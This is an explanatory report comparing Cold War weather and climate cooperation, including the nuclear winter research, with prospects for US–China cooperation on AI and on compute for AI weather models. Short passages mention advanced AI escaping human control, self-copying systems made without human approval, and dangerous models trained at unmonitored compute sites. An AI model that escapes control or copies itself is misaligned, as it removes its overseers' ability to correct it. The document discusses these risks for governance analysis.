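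Chip-hours can be a misleading measure of computation when chips differ in speed. Huawei used nearly seven times as many chip-hours for one Pangu-Weather model as ECMWF did for the AIFS, but fewer than three times as many operations, because Huawei's older chips performed fewer operations per hour.

The assumption about utilisation makes only a limited difference. If NVIDIA's chips had run at full speed throughout, FourCastNet 3 would have taken 3 × 10²³ operations. The true figure may well be lower than 10²³, because the model relies on specialised calculations on a sphere, which may suit the chips less well than a language model's calculations do.

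Sam McCandlish, co-founder and chief architect of the frontier AI developer Anthropic, wrote on X in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reported his post. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 1,000 times as large as FourCastNet 3's and 25,000 times as large as the 2024 AIFS's. For a Claude model that took a tenth as many operations, the ratios would be 100 and 2,500.

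These ratios leave out the largest models. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, another user pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. 机器之心 counts three unreleased models on Anthropic's charts, the latest considerably more capable than anything the company has released. The limit also applies to a single training run, and a laboratory needs many more chips for experiments and for serving its users.

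NVIDIA's first FourCastNet, in 2022, trained for 16 hours on 64 A100s, or about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. Three years later, NVIDIA was using about 260 times as much computation to train a weather model. But better forecasts don't always need more computing. The AIFS version that ECMWF now runs every day trained for a week on 32 newer chips, or about 5,400 chip-hours.

### Where the chips are

A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 84 million H100-hours at the same utilisation. The GPU cluster that ECMWF opened in 2025 has 120 chips. If they were as fast as H100s, the run would take 80 years. One of the European Union's planned "gigafactories", with 100,000 such chips, could finish it in about five weeks.

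The world's AI chips are very unevenly distributed. Mozaffari and colleagues report that only 32 countries have the very large data centres that AI cloud services need. They see this as a barrier to using AI weather models, but it is a bigger barrier to training large models. A weather service can run FourCastNet 3 on a single H100 chip and produce a 15-day forecast in a minute.

Even among those 32 countries, the differences are large. The October 2025 estimates that Abecassis and colleagues cite are over a year old, and companies have installed many more chips since, but the estimates still give an idea of the proportions. The last two columns show how long a training run would take if it used every AI chip in the country or group at once.

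| | AI computing (H100 equivalents) | FourCastNet 3 | A run of 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1,079,000 | 5 minutes | 3 days |
| China | 231,000 | 22 minutes | 15 days |
| Other G7 countries together | 79,000 | 1 hour | 6 weeks |

No developer could use all of a country's chips this way, because they belong to many owners and most are already in use. But the table shows that all of these countries have enough chips for AI weather forecasting. Each country's weather service needs only a few dozen GPUs, though it still depends on someone giving it time on them. The American advantage of nearly five to one over China matters much more at the frontier, because a laboratory with more chips can try more ideas and serve more users.

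Free data does not change where AI is built. The ERA5 climate dataset helped both American and Chinese developers, so it is unlikely to have changed which country is ahead. Shared computing can let a researcher in Nairobi use chips that remain in Lugano, Switzerland.

The less computing frontier AI needs, the more shared machines matter. In the LessWrong post, backslashN argues that Anthropic's figure is bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing sites, because smaller, unmonitored sites might be enough to train dangerous models. A pool the size of ECMWF's would not raise the same concern, but a public pool with tens of thousands of GPUs would, and its members would have to track what people train on it.

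### What carries over to frontier AI

A weather service could not turn its model into frontier AI by adding chips, because the model learns only how the atmosphere changes. Developers first train language models to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to teach the models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants, as Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. More training on ERA5 might improve the weather model's wind forecasts, but it would not produce any of these abilities.

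Success in general AI can lead to further success in a way that success in weather forecasting doesn't. Martin and Lin explain that technology companies collect data from their users, train better models on it and so attract more users. A weather app that gains a million users doesn't forecast any better, because its accuracy depends on satellites, balloons and weather stations. A country that led the world in AI weather models would not gain the kind of data that frontier developers use.

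Methods have mostly moved from general AI into meteorology. Bonev and colleagues note that most leading weather models reuse designs first developed for other tasks, such as the transformer, on which language models are based. FourCastNet 3 is an exception, but its developers designed it around the geometry of a sphere, which is useful for modelling a planet and not for processing text. The companies in the table also had strong AI groups before they took up weather, so they did not become strong in AI through their weather models.

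Engineering skills carry over better. FourCastNet 3 is too big for one GPU's memory, so its developers divided the model and its map of the atmosphere among 4 to 16 GPUs, and ran many of these groups in parallel. Language models also have to be spread over many GPUs, although developers usually divide them differently. ECMWF's engineers faced similar problems with the AIFS, and Lang and colleagues report that the software runs efficiently on at least 2,048 GPUs. People who can train a model efficiently on a thousand chips for three days have a skill that frontier laboratories need. In a country with few such people, a shared weather project could be a good way to train more, though some might then leave for better-paid jobs abroad.

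Chips that run weather models can be fully reused for general-purpose AI. The Alps supercomputer, for example, ran GraphCast for the Kenyan team and also served the developers of the language model Apertus. Whether a computing pool adds to general AI capability therefore depends on its size and on what its owners allow people to run. A pool that accepts only weather and climate projects will mostly produce better forecasts and some experienced engineers, while one that accepts any AI project could also help new developers build general-purpose models.

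## What Cold War cooperation in weather and climate science did to the arms race

No AI consortium is old enough to show how decades of joint science affect a rivalry, but the Cold War offers a longer record. American and Soviet scientists exchanged weather data, climate models and visits for more than thirty years. Over roughly the same period, their governments' combined stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 6,000 in 1957 to more than 60,000 in 1986. Sharing Earth science does not stop an arms race by itself, though it may have made this one less dangerous or helped to end it. The cases differ in what the scientists shared and who listened to them.

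### The International Geophysical Year

During the International Geophysical Year (IGY), from July 1957 to December 1958, scientists in 67 nations made coordinated observations around the world in 11 fields, according to NASA. They sent the results to World Data Centers in the United States, the Soviet Union and several other countries, so each superpower had its own set of the data.

The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Doing Things with Data* describes a project on why such open exchange was possible during the Cold War. Part of the answer, according to the historian Goossen, is that American security strategists wanted worldwide help because submarines and ballistic missiles required knowledge of the whole Earth, while leading scientists presented the work as peaceful and non-political. A missile's accuracy, for example, depends on gravity along its path, which no country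 could measure everywhere alone, so sharing data was compatible with preparing for war.

Both superpowers also promised to launch satellites for the IGY. The United States announced its plan more than two years before Sputnik (ASK Magazine, 2013) and said the data would benefit scientists everywhere. The Eisenhower administration also privately hoped that a scientific satellite would establish the right to fly over other countries, which it would need for spy satellites.

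The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, using a rocket it had developed to carry nuclear warheads. Americans concluded that Soviet missiles could soon reach them, and their government spent heavily on missiles and space. By 1962 the two countries had nearly 29,000 warheads. Both missile programmes were older than the International Geophysical Year (IGY), so the IGY did not cause this build-up, but it gave the programmes a public deadline and made it easy to see which country was ahead.

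The IGY also led directly to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The International Geophysical Year* (2026). Twelve countries, including both superpowers, agreed to keep military bases and nuclear explosions out of Antarctica and to let each other inspect their stations. This is probably the clearest case of shared Earth science leading to arms control. The treaty required little sacrifice from the superpowers, because neither had weapons in Antarctica to give up.

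### The World Weather Watch

Forecasting weather more than a few days ahead requires observations from far beyond one country's borders. In September 1961 President Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that countries cooperate on weather prediction. The next year an American meteorologist, Harry Wexler, and a Soviet one, Viktor Bugaev, drafted a plan for what became the World Weather Watch. Under the Watch, national weather services observe at agreed times and exchange the results in common formats through the World Meteorological Organization. Washington, Moscow and Melbourne became the programme's world centres.

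Soviet leaders sent nuclear missiles to Cuba in the same year that Wexler and Bugaev wrote their plan. Over the following decade, the Soviet Union went from a few dozen intercontinental missiles to about 1,500.

The weather exchange survived all this, and forecasters still rely on the network that grew out of it. Either superpower would have spoiled its own forecasts by leaving, so neither could learn much about the other's military plans from seeing it stay.

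### A Soviet modeller in Colorado

In May 1972 the American and Soviet governments signed an agreement on environmental protection, in the same week as their first limits on strategic missiles. Six years later, the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Aleksandrov came to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado under that agreement.

Aleksandrov's superior, Nikita Moiseev of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computer Center in Moscow, wanted to model the climate and all life on Earth together. The Soviet Union already had climate models. *The Power of Systems* (Rindzevičiūtė, 2016) explains that a visitor who borrowed a model had to rebuild it alongside people who knew it, and so learned how to run and improve it. The work also went much faster on American computers. Aleksandrov's hosts liked him and extended his stay from five months to eight.

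American officials had told NCAR never to let Aleksandrov near the computer, but the scientists ignored this. According to *The Curious Case of Vladimir Alexandrov* (Revkin, 1986), he used its Cray-1 supercomputer for more than 120 hours, always under supervision. The Soviet computer in Moscow, a BESM-6, could not read the Cray's video output, so Aleksandrov filmed the screen with a handheld camera and posted the cassette home. Moiseev flew 3,000 kilometres to Novosibirsk to show it to experts on Siberian winds, who recognised a typical local weather pattern. By 1980 the Computer Center had a working model.

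In this case the rivals shared skill as well as data. American intelligence officers noticed that Soviet scientists gained the most from the exchange. In January 1985 the American embassy in Moscow wrote on Aleksandrov's visa that he could have no "direct or indirect access to supercomputers", a condition it had never before put on a Soviet scientist's visa. He disappeared in Madrid that March, and nobody has established what happened to him.

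### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that smoke from fires after a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to cool the Earth. Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues, known by their initials as TTAPS, then calculated the effect and called it nuclear winter. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war put 225 million tons of smoke into the air and cooled land in the Northern Hemisphere by up to 30°C.

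The result depends heavily on how much light the smoke absorbs. If scattered light is left out, the share of sunlight from directly overhead that gets through is

e^(−τ)

where τ, the optical depth, measures how opaque the cloud is. Reasonable assumptions about the particles could give values of τ from 0.02 to 3, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984). At 0.02 about 98 per cent of the light arrives, and at 3 only 5 per cent does.

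TTAPS had treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. Aleksandrov had a three-dimensional model, and in 1983 he and his colleague Georgii Stenchikov used it to simulate the climate for a year after a war. The grid was coarse, with two layers of air and cells about 1,300 kilometres from north to south. Each simulated year took about 40 hours on the BESM-6, compared with about eight minutes on a Cray. A photo caption in the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016) describes him studying nuclear winter on American supercomputers, but both Rindzevičiūtė and the CIA place these runs in Moscow.

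The two countries' scientists presented their results together in autumn 1983, over a live television link between Washington and Moscow. Sagan pressed the head of the Soviet weather agency, Yuri Izrael, to share data from nuclear tests. Izrael avoided the question, though one participant later told Rindzevičiūtė that he had such data.

Many people took the Soviet result as independent confirmation, but the CIA disagreed. It noted that the model, the data and the idea all came from the United States, and that the Soviet scientists had declined to run both countries' models on identical inputs. They had also treated dust as if it absorbed light like smoke, and had assumed that the cloud absorbed all the sunlight, when 50 to 70 per cent was more reasonable. Their model predicted that the United States would cool by about 40°C, while later Western models that included the oceans predicted around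 10°C. Soviet scientists admitted the errors in private but repeated the severe results in public. The CIA had reasons to suspect propaganda, and a few Western scientists thought its verdict too harsh, but the specific errors are hard to dismiss.

Better support came from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory with little reason to want the result. Its own study in August 1983 assumed a war with some 6,300 warheads and also found cooling of up to 30°C in continental areas, according to the National Security Archive's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024). The physicist Edward Teller, who had co-founded the laboratory and wanted to weaken the theory, conceded that he could not rule it out.

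About 300 scientists then worked on a larger international assessment and concluded that a major nuclear war could put most of the world's people at risk of starvation, mainly because crops would fail.

### A belief about the cost of war

Nuclear winter could affect military planning without making anyone friendlier. Suppose a government is considering a surprise attack. Let q be the chance that the attack destroys all the enemy's weapons, R the damage from retaliation if it does not, and W the damage that smoke from the attack does to the attacker's own country. The expected loss is

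(1 − q)R + W

If q is 0.9, R is 100 and W is zero, the expected loss is 10. If W is 40, the expected loss is 50, and even a perfectly successful attack brings a loss of 40. W does not depend on the rival's intentions.

Goodwill makes one side in a trust dilemma more confident that the other will hold back. A shared model of the smoke from a nuclear war instead changes how much harm each government expects from one, so it can influence them even if they still distrust each other. They have to believe the model, though, and it probably helped that each had its own scientists who had run one.

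The prospect of a more destructive war does not necessarily lead governments to cut their weapons. At a meeting in Helsinki in 1983, Moiseev at first argued that nuclear winter strengthened deterrence because it made war even less attractive. His audience wanted disarmament, and he later came to agree. But nuclear winter could also weaken deterrence, because a government that believes in it may doubt that its enemy would retaliate on a huge scale.

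Planners could also change their targets. In the TTAPS calculations, 100 megatons on cities cooled the climate considerably, while 3,000 megatons on military sites away from cities did less damage than the main scenario. The CIA thought that Soviet leaders, if convinced that nuclear winter was real, might choose smaller, more accurate warheads or even put more effort into biological weapons. It also noted that wind would carry smoke from America and Europe to the Soviet Union sooner than it would carry Soviet smoke to America.

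The argument for deep cuts rested on Sagan's suggestion that somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads might be enough to set off a nuclear winter. If so, most of the superpowers' arsenals were useless even for winning a war. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at NCAR, rejected any fixed threshold because the effect varied with the season and with what burned.

### Did Soviet leaders listen?

The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, said he had briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the general staff on nuclear winter. But in December 1984 the CIA expected no change in Soviet weapons policy "solely as a result" of the research, though it admitted it did not know what the leaders privately thought.

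Three months later, Mikhail Gorbachev took power. American scientists who had been discussing arms control with Velikhov and the space scientist Roald Sagdeev then discovered that both men were advising him. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021), the physicist Frank von Hippel recalls that the Americans had hoped, but had not known, that their contacts were influential. This channel gave the scientists a way to get their climate findings to Gorbachev, although their climate modelling had not created it.

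Gorbachev credited the models, saying in Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000) that the work of Russian and American scientists on nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us". By then he led an environmental organisation, and the interviewer had just asked him about nuclear weapons and the environment together, so the answer suited both his role and the question. An earlier remark may be better evidence. Gorbachev named Sagan as a major influence when he met Reagan in 1988, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*.

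Historians disagree about how much nuclear winter research affected the arms race. In a review of the debate, Knoblauch (2014) reports that Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history of nuclear winter, found that it did little to shape policy. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that the theory influenced debate on both sides, and Knoblauch agrees that it may have given Gorbachev one more reason to cut military commitments and help a failing economy. Von Hippel doubted its influence in the 1980s but now thinks that the Soviet scientists strongly affected Gorbachev's decision to reduce the arsenal. Rindzevičiūtė thinks that historians have focused too narrowly on treaties, and that the project mainly changed how Soviet scientists and officials thought about governing the environment.

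Gorbachev's actions fit more than one explanation. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Under the treaty he and Reagan signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. But both countries kept many times the number of warheads that Sagan thought dangerous. Gorbachev also faced a weak economy, the cost of matching American missile defences and, from April 1986, the Chernobyl disaster. Research on nuclear winter most likely strengthened a belief in disarmament that he had other reasons to hold.

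The Soviet state used the scientists' warnings selectively. It publicised nuclear winter abroad as an argument against American weapons. At home, popular science magazines carried articles on it, but the authorities imprisoned Vladimir Brodsky, a dissident who used the theory to protest against Soviet weapons as well.

### Did American leaders?

In archive footage from February 1985 shown by Retro Report, Reagan mentioned nuclear winter and said that many reputable scientists expected a nuclear war would have no winner. He was already negotiating and already wanted to make nuclear weapons obsolete, so the remark is weak evidence that the science changed his mind.

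His administration fitted the theory into its existing plans. A month later, the defence secretary sent Congress a report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), which discussed what the findings meant for deterrence, new weapons, arms reductions and missile defence. Badash argues that the administration used nuclear winter to defend deterrence and even to promote missile defence. If a few hundred explosions could ruin the climate, a shield that prevented most of them would look more valuable.

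The clearest American result was research funding, with Reagan approving $50 million for atmospheric science in 1984. *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023) concludes that the consequences of nuclear use have remained "only incidental" to nuclear policy in the forty years since. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) recounts how the debate over nuclear winter faded after the Cold War.

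Seismologists had a more practical effect on arms control. Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but American officials said nobody could verify a permanent ban. In 1986 a private American group and the Soviet Academy agreed to place American seismometers near the main Soviet test site, and scientists installed them that July. The United States kept testing, but Soviet officials had let foreign monitors into one of their most secret regions. This was better evidence of their willingness to accept inspections than decades of sharing weather reports.

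### IIASA and CERN

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) was the closest thing the superpowers had to a joint research centre. President Johnson's administration proposed it in the mid-1960s, and the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded it in 1972. Its researchers, based outside Vienna, studied food, water, energy and the environment, and its rules excluded classified data.

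The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) gave Soviet and Western modellers years of contact, although the nuclear winter work took place elsewhere. The Soviet mathematician Nikita Moiseev tried and failed to start a joint project at IIASA on modelling the biosphere. The contact also depended on politics in Washington. The Reagan administration stopped paying for American membership in 1982, and a private academy had to take over the membership.

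The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes IIASA as the model for a joint institute on AI safety. It argues that spying never became a major problem at IIASA because the research was not secret, and that most AI safety research is public too. Relying on public research would protect a joint institute from spying, but it would also limit what the institute could study. IIASA could study energy without access to missiles, but testing whether a frontier model is safe usually requires access to the model.

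CERN, which advocates of a joint AI laboratory often cite, kept similar contacts in physics. Its founding convention bars military work. In 1967 it agreed to cooperate with the Soviet Union on a particle accelerator at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, that was soon to be the most powerful in the world. CERN supplied equipment, and Western physicists ran experiments there.

This cooperation continued after Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, and physicists value it as proof that scientists can work together despite political conflict. But the two superpowers added thousands of warheads during those years. CERN was acceptable to both sides because it excluded military work, which also kept its physicists away from the people who decided on weapons.

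### When climate computers fed rivalry

Supercomputers caused disputes even between allies. In 1996 NCAR chose machines from the Japanese company NEC for its climate models, a deal worth about $35 million. Cray, the American company whose machine Aleksandrov had used, complained that NEC was selling below cost. The US government agreed and in 1997 imposed a duty of 454 per cent, which would have raised the cost of an NEC machine to an American buyer more than fivefold.

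NCAR never received the computers, so American climate scientists had to work without the machines that many of them thought best for their models. Cray ended the dispute in 2001, when NEC invested in the company and let it sell NEC's supercomputers in North America. The dispute was over trade with a country that nobody saw as a military threat, yet the government still put an American industry ahead of climate research when the two conflicted.

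In 2002 Japan switched on the Earth Simulator, a supercomputer in Yokohama for studying climate and earthquakes. It ran the standard speed test at 35.9 trillion calculations a second, compared with 7.2 trillion for the previous record holder, which simulated nuclear weapons at Livermore. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps compile the world ranking of supercomputers, called the Japanese machine "Computenik", after Sputnik.

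An American government task force responded to the Earth Simulator by drawing up plans to revive high-end computing, and in 2004 Congress passed a law to support it. The Department of Energy set up a new centre at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which later ran Summit, the largest American machine in the COVID-19 computing pool. An IBM computer replaced the Earth Simulator as the world's top-ranked supercomputer in November 2004.

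Japanese scientists had invited foreign colleagues to work on the Earth Simulator, and their results helped climate research everywhere. The US government still responded by building faster machines. A world climate centre could provoke the same reaction if governments saw its computer as a sign of one country's lead.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Historians and campaigners tend to write about cooperation that had dramatic results. Hundreds of exchanges on soils, rivers and earthquakes had no results that anyone remembers, so the famous cases probably make joint science look more powerful than it was. The supercomputer disputes are also unrepresentative, because a computer delivered without a dispute would not have made the news.

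The order of events is also weak evidence of cause. The environmental agreement and the missile limits of 1972 both came from an easing of tension, so neither need have caused the other. The number of warheads grew after the IGY and the World Weather Watch. It fell after the research on nuclear winter, but only once a new Soviet leader had taken over.

Rivals can share valuable data for decades without slowing an arms race, as they did through the World Weather Watch. Joint science can also lead to a limited agreement on weapons, as it did with the Antarctic Treaty. These cases are too few to show how likely either outcome would be for a new consortium.

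### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Climate modellers could study a consequence of nuclear war because burning cities would change the climate, but they have no comparable finding about frontier AI. The closer parallel to nuclear winter is Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race to superintelligence endangers even the winner. Rivals would need joint research on AI itself to test that argument.

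Similar research on the dangers of AI would have a harder time convincing leaders than nuclear winter research did. The physics of smoke and sunlight was well understood, even if the amount of smoke was not, and Hiroshima had shown what a single bomb could do. Researchers have no agreed way to calculate whether an advanced AI system would escape human control, so a government that wants to race can more easily dismiss the danger as speculation.

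Restraint also means giving up more with AI because, as Goldstein and Salib argue, frontier AI has civilian uses that missiles lack. More people would have to agree to it, too. Velikhov could take a result to one man with the power to act on it, while someone in his position today would also have to persuade company directors and investors.

Pandemic research comes closer to having the effect that nuclear winter research had. If AI makes it easier to design a dangerous virus, American and Chinese epidemiologists could jointly model how fast it would spread back to the country that released it. In the formula for a surprise attack, the damage to that country would be another W, which it would suffer even if its enemy never retaliated. A convincing result might discourage both governments from developing such weapons, or persuade them to restrict AI models that help design viruses. It would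 be a much weaker reason for them to slow down the rest of frontier AI.

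## What the United States and China have done

American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. They published over 46,000 in a decade, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which used data from Georgetown University. The two countries are still rivals in AI, so joint research alone has not been enough to calm their rivalry.

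### Joint papers

The number of AI papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 per cent in the final year, according to Stanford University figures cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). The paper also shows that the share of machine-learning papers with international co-authors fell from 2020 to 2024, which it attributes to fewer joint US-Chinese papers.

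China now publishes so much more than it used to that a simple count can mislead. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an analysis by an Australian policy institute of more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies, therefore also uses a measure it calls collaboration intensity:

intensity = joint work / √(American output × Chinese output)

Suppose each country publishes 100 papers and they write 10 together, an intensity of 10 per cent. If China's output then rises to 400 and the joint papers to 15, the intensity falls to 15/200, or 7.5 per cent, even though the two countries write more papers together.

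ASPI found that joint research between the United States and China had fallen since 2019, and that its intensity had fallen further, back towards its 2005 level. Americans were involved in nearly half of China's international research in 2016, but are now involved in just over a quarter.

ASPI attributes the decline in collaboration to security policy, above all the China Initiative, under which the US Justice Department investigated researchers with Chinese ties from 2018 to 2022. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) argues that policy probably does not explain most of it. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 subjects the paper examined, by 17.3 percentage points in psychology and 2.7 in engineering. Restrictions aimed at sensitive technology should have reduced collaboration more in engineering than in psychology. The paper's main explanation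 is that China has more good scientists and needs foreign partners less. China's closed borders during the pandemic may also have contributed. Growth in China's own research could explain the smaller share of papers with foreign co-authors, but not why the amount of joint work with Americans also fell.

The two countries began drifting apart well before 2018. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, took almost 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and calculated how many each pair of countries would have written together if they had chosen partners at random, given how much each collaborates overall. They then measured the gap:

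z = (actual joint papers − expected joint papers) / standard deviation

In 2017–2021 the United States had unusually close ties (z above 2) with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had no such tie with each other. The number of joint US–Chinese papers had multiplied since 2000 but had fallen further below the number expected. Britain and Germany formed closer ties with the United States and weaker ties with China, while France, Italy, Canada and Japan formed closer ties with both.

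Recent events have made scientists warier. In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference run by a foundation in San Diego, published rules that appeared to ban Huawei and dozens of other Chinese organisations under American sanctions. The organisers blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and reversed the rules after four days. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that by then Chinese scientific bodies had withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott. One of them still refuses to count papers at the 2026 conference towards a scientist's record. Ren Mengye of New York University told the magazine that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

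China was still the leading foreign partner of American AI researchers in 2024, according to Ellis (2025) in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who studied 1.4 million papers, call the years since 2022 a period of "strategic bifurcation".

The years before 2019 matter more than the years since for judging whether joint research slows an arms race. American and Chinese scientists wrote a growing number of papers together on AI itself, rather than on applications such as rainfall forecasting, while Washington began to treat the exchange as a leak of knowledge. The rivalry then reduced the joint work, and there is little sign of an effect in the other direction, though nobody knows how the two governments would have behaved if their scientists had never worked together.

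### Science agreements without AI, and climate bodies without America

The two governments have had a science agreement since 1979. In December 2024, after more than a year of difficult negotiations, they extended it by five years and narrowed it to basic research. It still covers climate, oceanography and the collection of influenza data, but excludes AI and semiconductors (Lan, 2024, *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, objected even to this narrower agreement and accused the departing Biden administration of trying to constrain its successor (McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*).

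The extension allows American and Chinese agencies to exchange ocean temperatures, but it does not cover building an AI model together from those temperatures. A climate AI consortium would combine the two. The negotiators excluded AI to protect cooperation on easier subjects, which suggests they doubted that cooperation would spread from easy subjects to hard ones.

The American government then withdrew from much of the world's climate cooperation. It left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the underlying UN climate treaty in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). President Trump's memorandum of 7 January 2026 ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments.

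The United States had in practice already left the IPCC. In March 2025 it missed a full meeting of the panel in Hangzhou, China, its first absence since the panel was founded in 1988. NASA ended its contract for the staff who supported one of the panel's three working groups. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* calculates that the United States had provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions to the panel, some $67 million. The United States gave nothing in 2025.

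American scientists have stayed involved. Carbon Brief counts 55 authors from American institutions in the panel's next assessment, though the US government nominated none of them. Charities have helped pay for their travel. These scientists can keep up friendships with Chinese colleagues, but Chinese officials cannot infer the White House's intentions from their participation.

The administration said that the bodies no longer served American interests, and it had been hostile to climate policy from the start. The withdrawals were not a move in the AI race, but they still matter to anyone hoping to use climate research as a bridge to China, because the pool has to include both governments.

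China has been more willing to collaborate. In July 2026 Chinese state media announced a research agreement with the European Union on climate and agriculture for 2025–2027, despite trade disputes between the two (Dang, 2026, *China, EU pushing ahead on joint research despite trade tensions*). The agreement shows that joint climate work can continue during such disputes, but it did not end them.

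### What joint work can give away

Governments have reasons to be careful about joint AI research. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks:

- The work may make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. For example, developers first used training on human feedback to make language models behave better, and it also made them more useful.
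- It may help the rival more than it helps the country that shares.
- It may reveal secrets. Partners who want to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a power grid need to know where the grid is weak.
- It may give a partner the chance to do harm, by hiding a flaw in shared software or misusing shared computers.

Bucknall and colleagues then apply these risks to four kinds of AI safety research. *Verification* means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. *Protocols* are agreed procedures, such as those for reporting accidents. *Infrastructure* includes shared software and computers, and *evaluations* are tests of what a model can do.

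| | More capable AI everywhere | Special help to the rival | Lost secrets | Openings for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Mostly avoidable | Inspectors may learn about chips and security | A partner may build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Avoidable | Few, though states may bend standards their way |
| Infrastructure | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Possible, but partners would probably notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of chips, hidden flaws |
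| Evaluations | Unlikely | Methods that bring out a model's full ability may help | High for cyberattacks, low for bias | Depends on access to the models |

A group of experts, including several people who work on international AI agreements, judged that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. This is their opinion and not a measurement, but there is a precedent for such cooperation. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union how to build basic locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion, which made Soviet weapons harder to set off by mistake without making American ones less useful.

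### The same test for weather and disease

Weather and epidemic models fall outside the paper's subject, but its four risks apply to them well.

A global weather model does not advance frontier AI. Building one together would give neither country much advantage over the other, because Chinese and American developers have both trained strong models on Europe's free ERA5 data. Weather models do have military uses, though a shared one would give both countries' navies the same forecast. The Allies delayed the Normandy landings by a day in June 1944 because of a forecast, and any navy crossing the Taiwan Strait would want to know about wind and waves.

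A very precise model of the strait would be harder to build jointly because it would need dense measurements from the strait's coasts and waters. Each government would probably keep such data to itself, partly because temperatures below the surface affect how far sonar can detect a submarine. A joint project that asked for the data could create the suspicion it was meant to reduce. Tampering is less of a worry because forecasters compare several models every day and check them against the next day's weather, so they would soon notice if one had gone wrong.

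Sharing chips would be riskier than sharing forecasts because chips have many uses, which Bucknall and colleagues see as the problem with all shared infrastructure. One advantage they point out is that partners who use the same machine can more easily see what the others run on it.

Epidemic models vary more in how risky they are to share. A forecast of next week's hospital admissions reveals very little, particularly in a forecast hub, where teams keep their data to themselves. A joint model that uses virus genomes to predict which mutations will spread faster or escape a vaccine could help health officials prepare for the next variant, but it could also help someone designing a weapon choose one. Detailed surveillance data would also show a rival how long a country takes to detect an outbreak.

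Governments learn least about their rivals from the safest joint projects on weather and disease. Verification research is also among the safer kinds of joint work by Bucknall and colleagues' standards, but it could directly help the two countries check a future agreement on frontier AI. They suggest testing such checks on an international computing cluster for safety research, and a climate cluster might also work.

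### Dialogues that outlasted the climate channel

Yaqi Li, a graduate in international relations, argues that U.S.–China cooperation on AI governance research has grown while other kinds of cooperation shrank. His China Focus essay, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, was a runner-up in a 2026 contest run by a blog at UC San Diego. Li concedes that the two governments were further apart on AI policy than at any time in a decade, but says the research "did not collapse; it intensified".

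The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019 and produced a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions side by side. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought leading scientists from both countries together five times since October 2023. At the Beijing session, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI developers should not cross, such as building systems that copy themselves without human approval. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed a list of research priorities in Singapore.

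This shows that the work continued, but it is weak evidence that the work intensified, because Li gives no yearly count of meetings, participants or joint publications. Twelve rounds in six or seven years is about two a year, which is equally consistent with a steady pace. The bibliometric studies cover AI research in general, not its governance, so they do not directly contradict Li, but they make growth in governance work look like an exception that needs stronger evidence.

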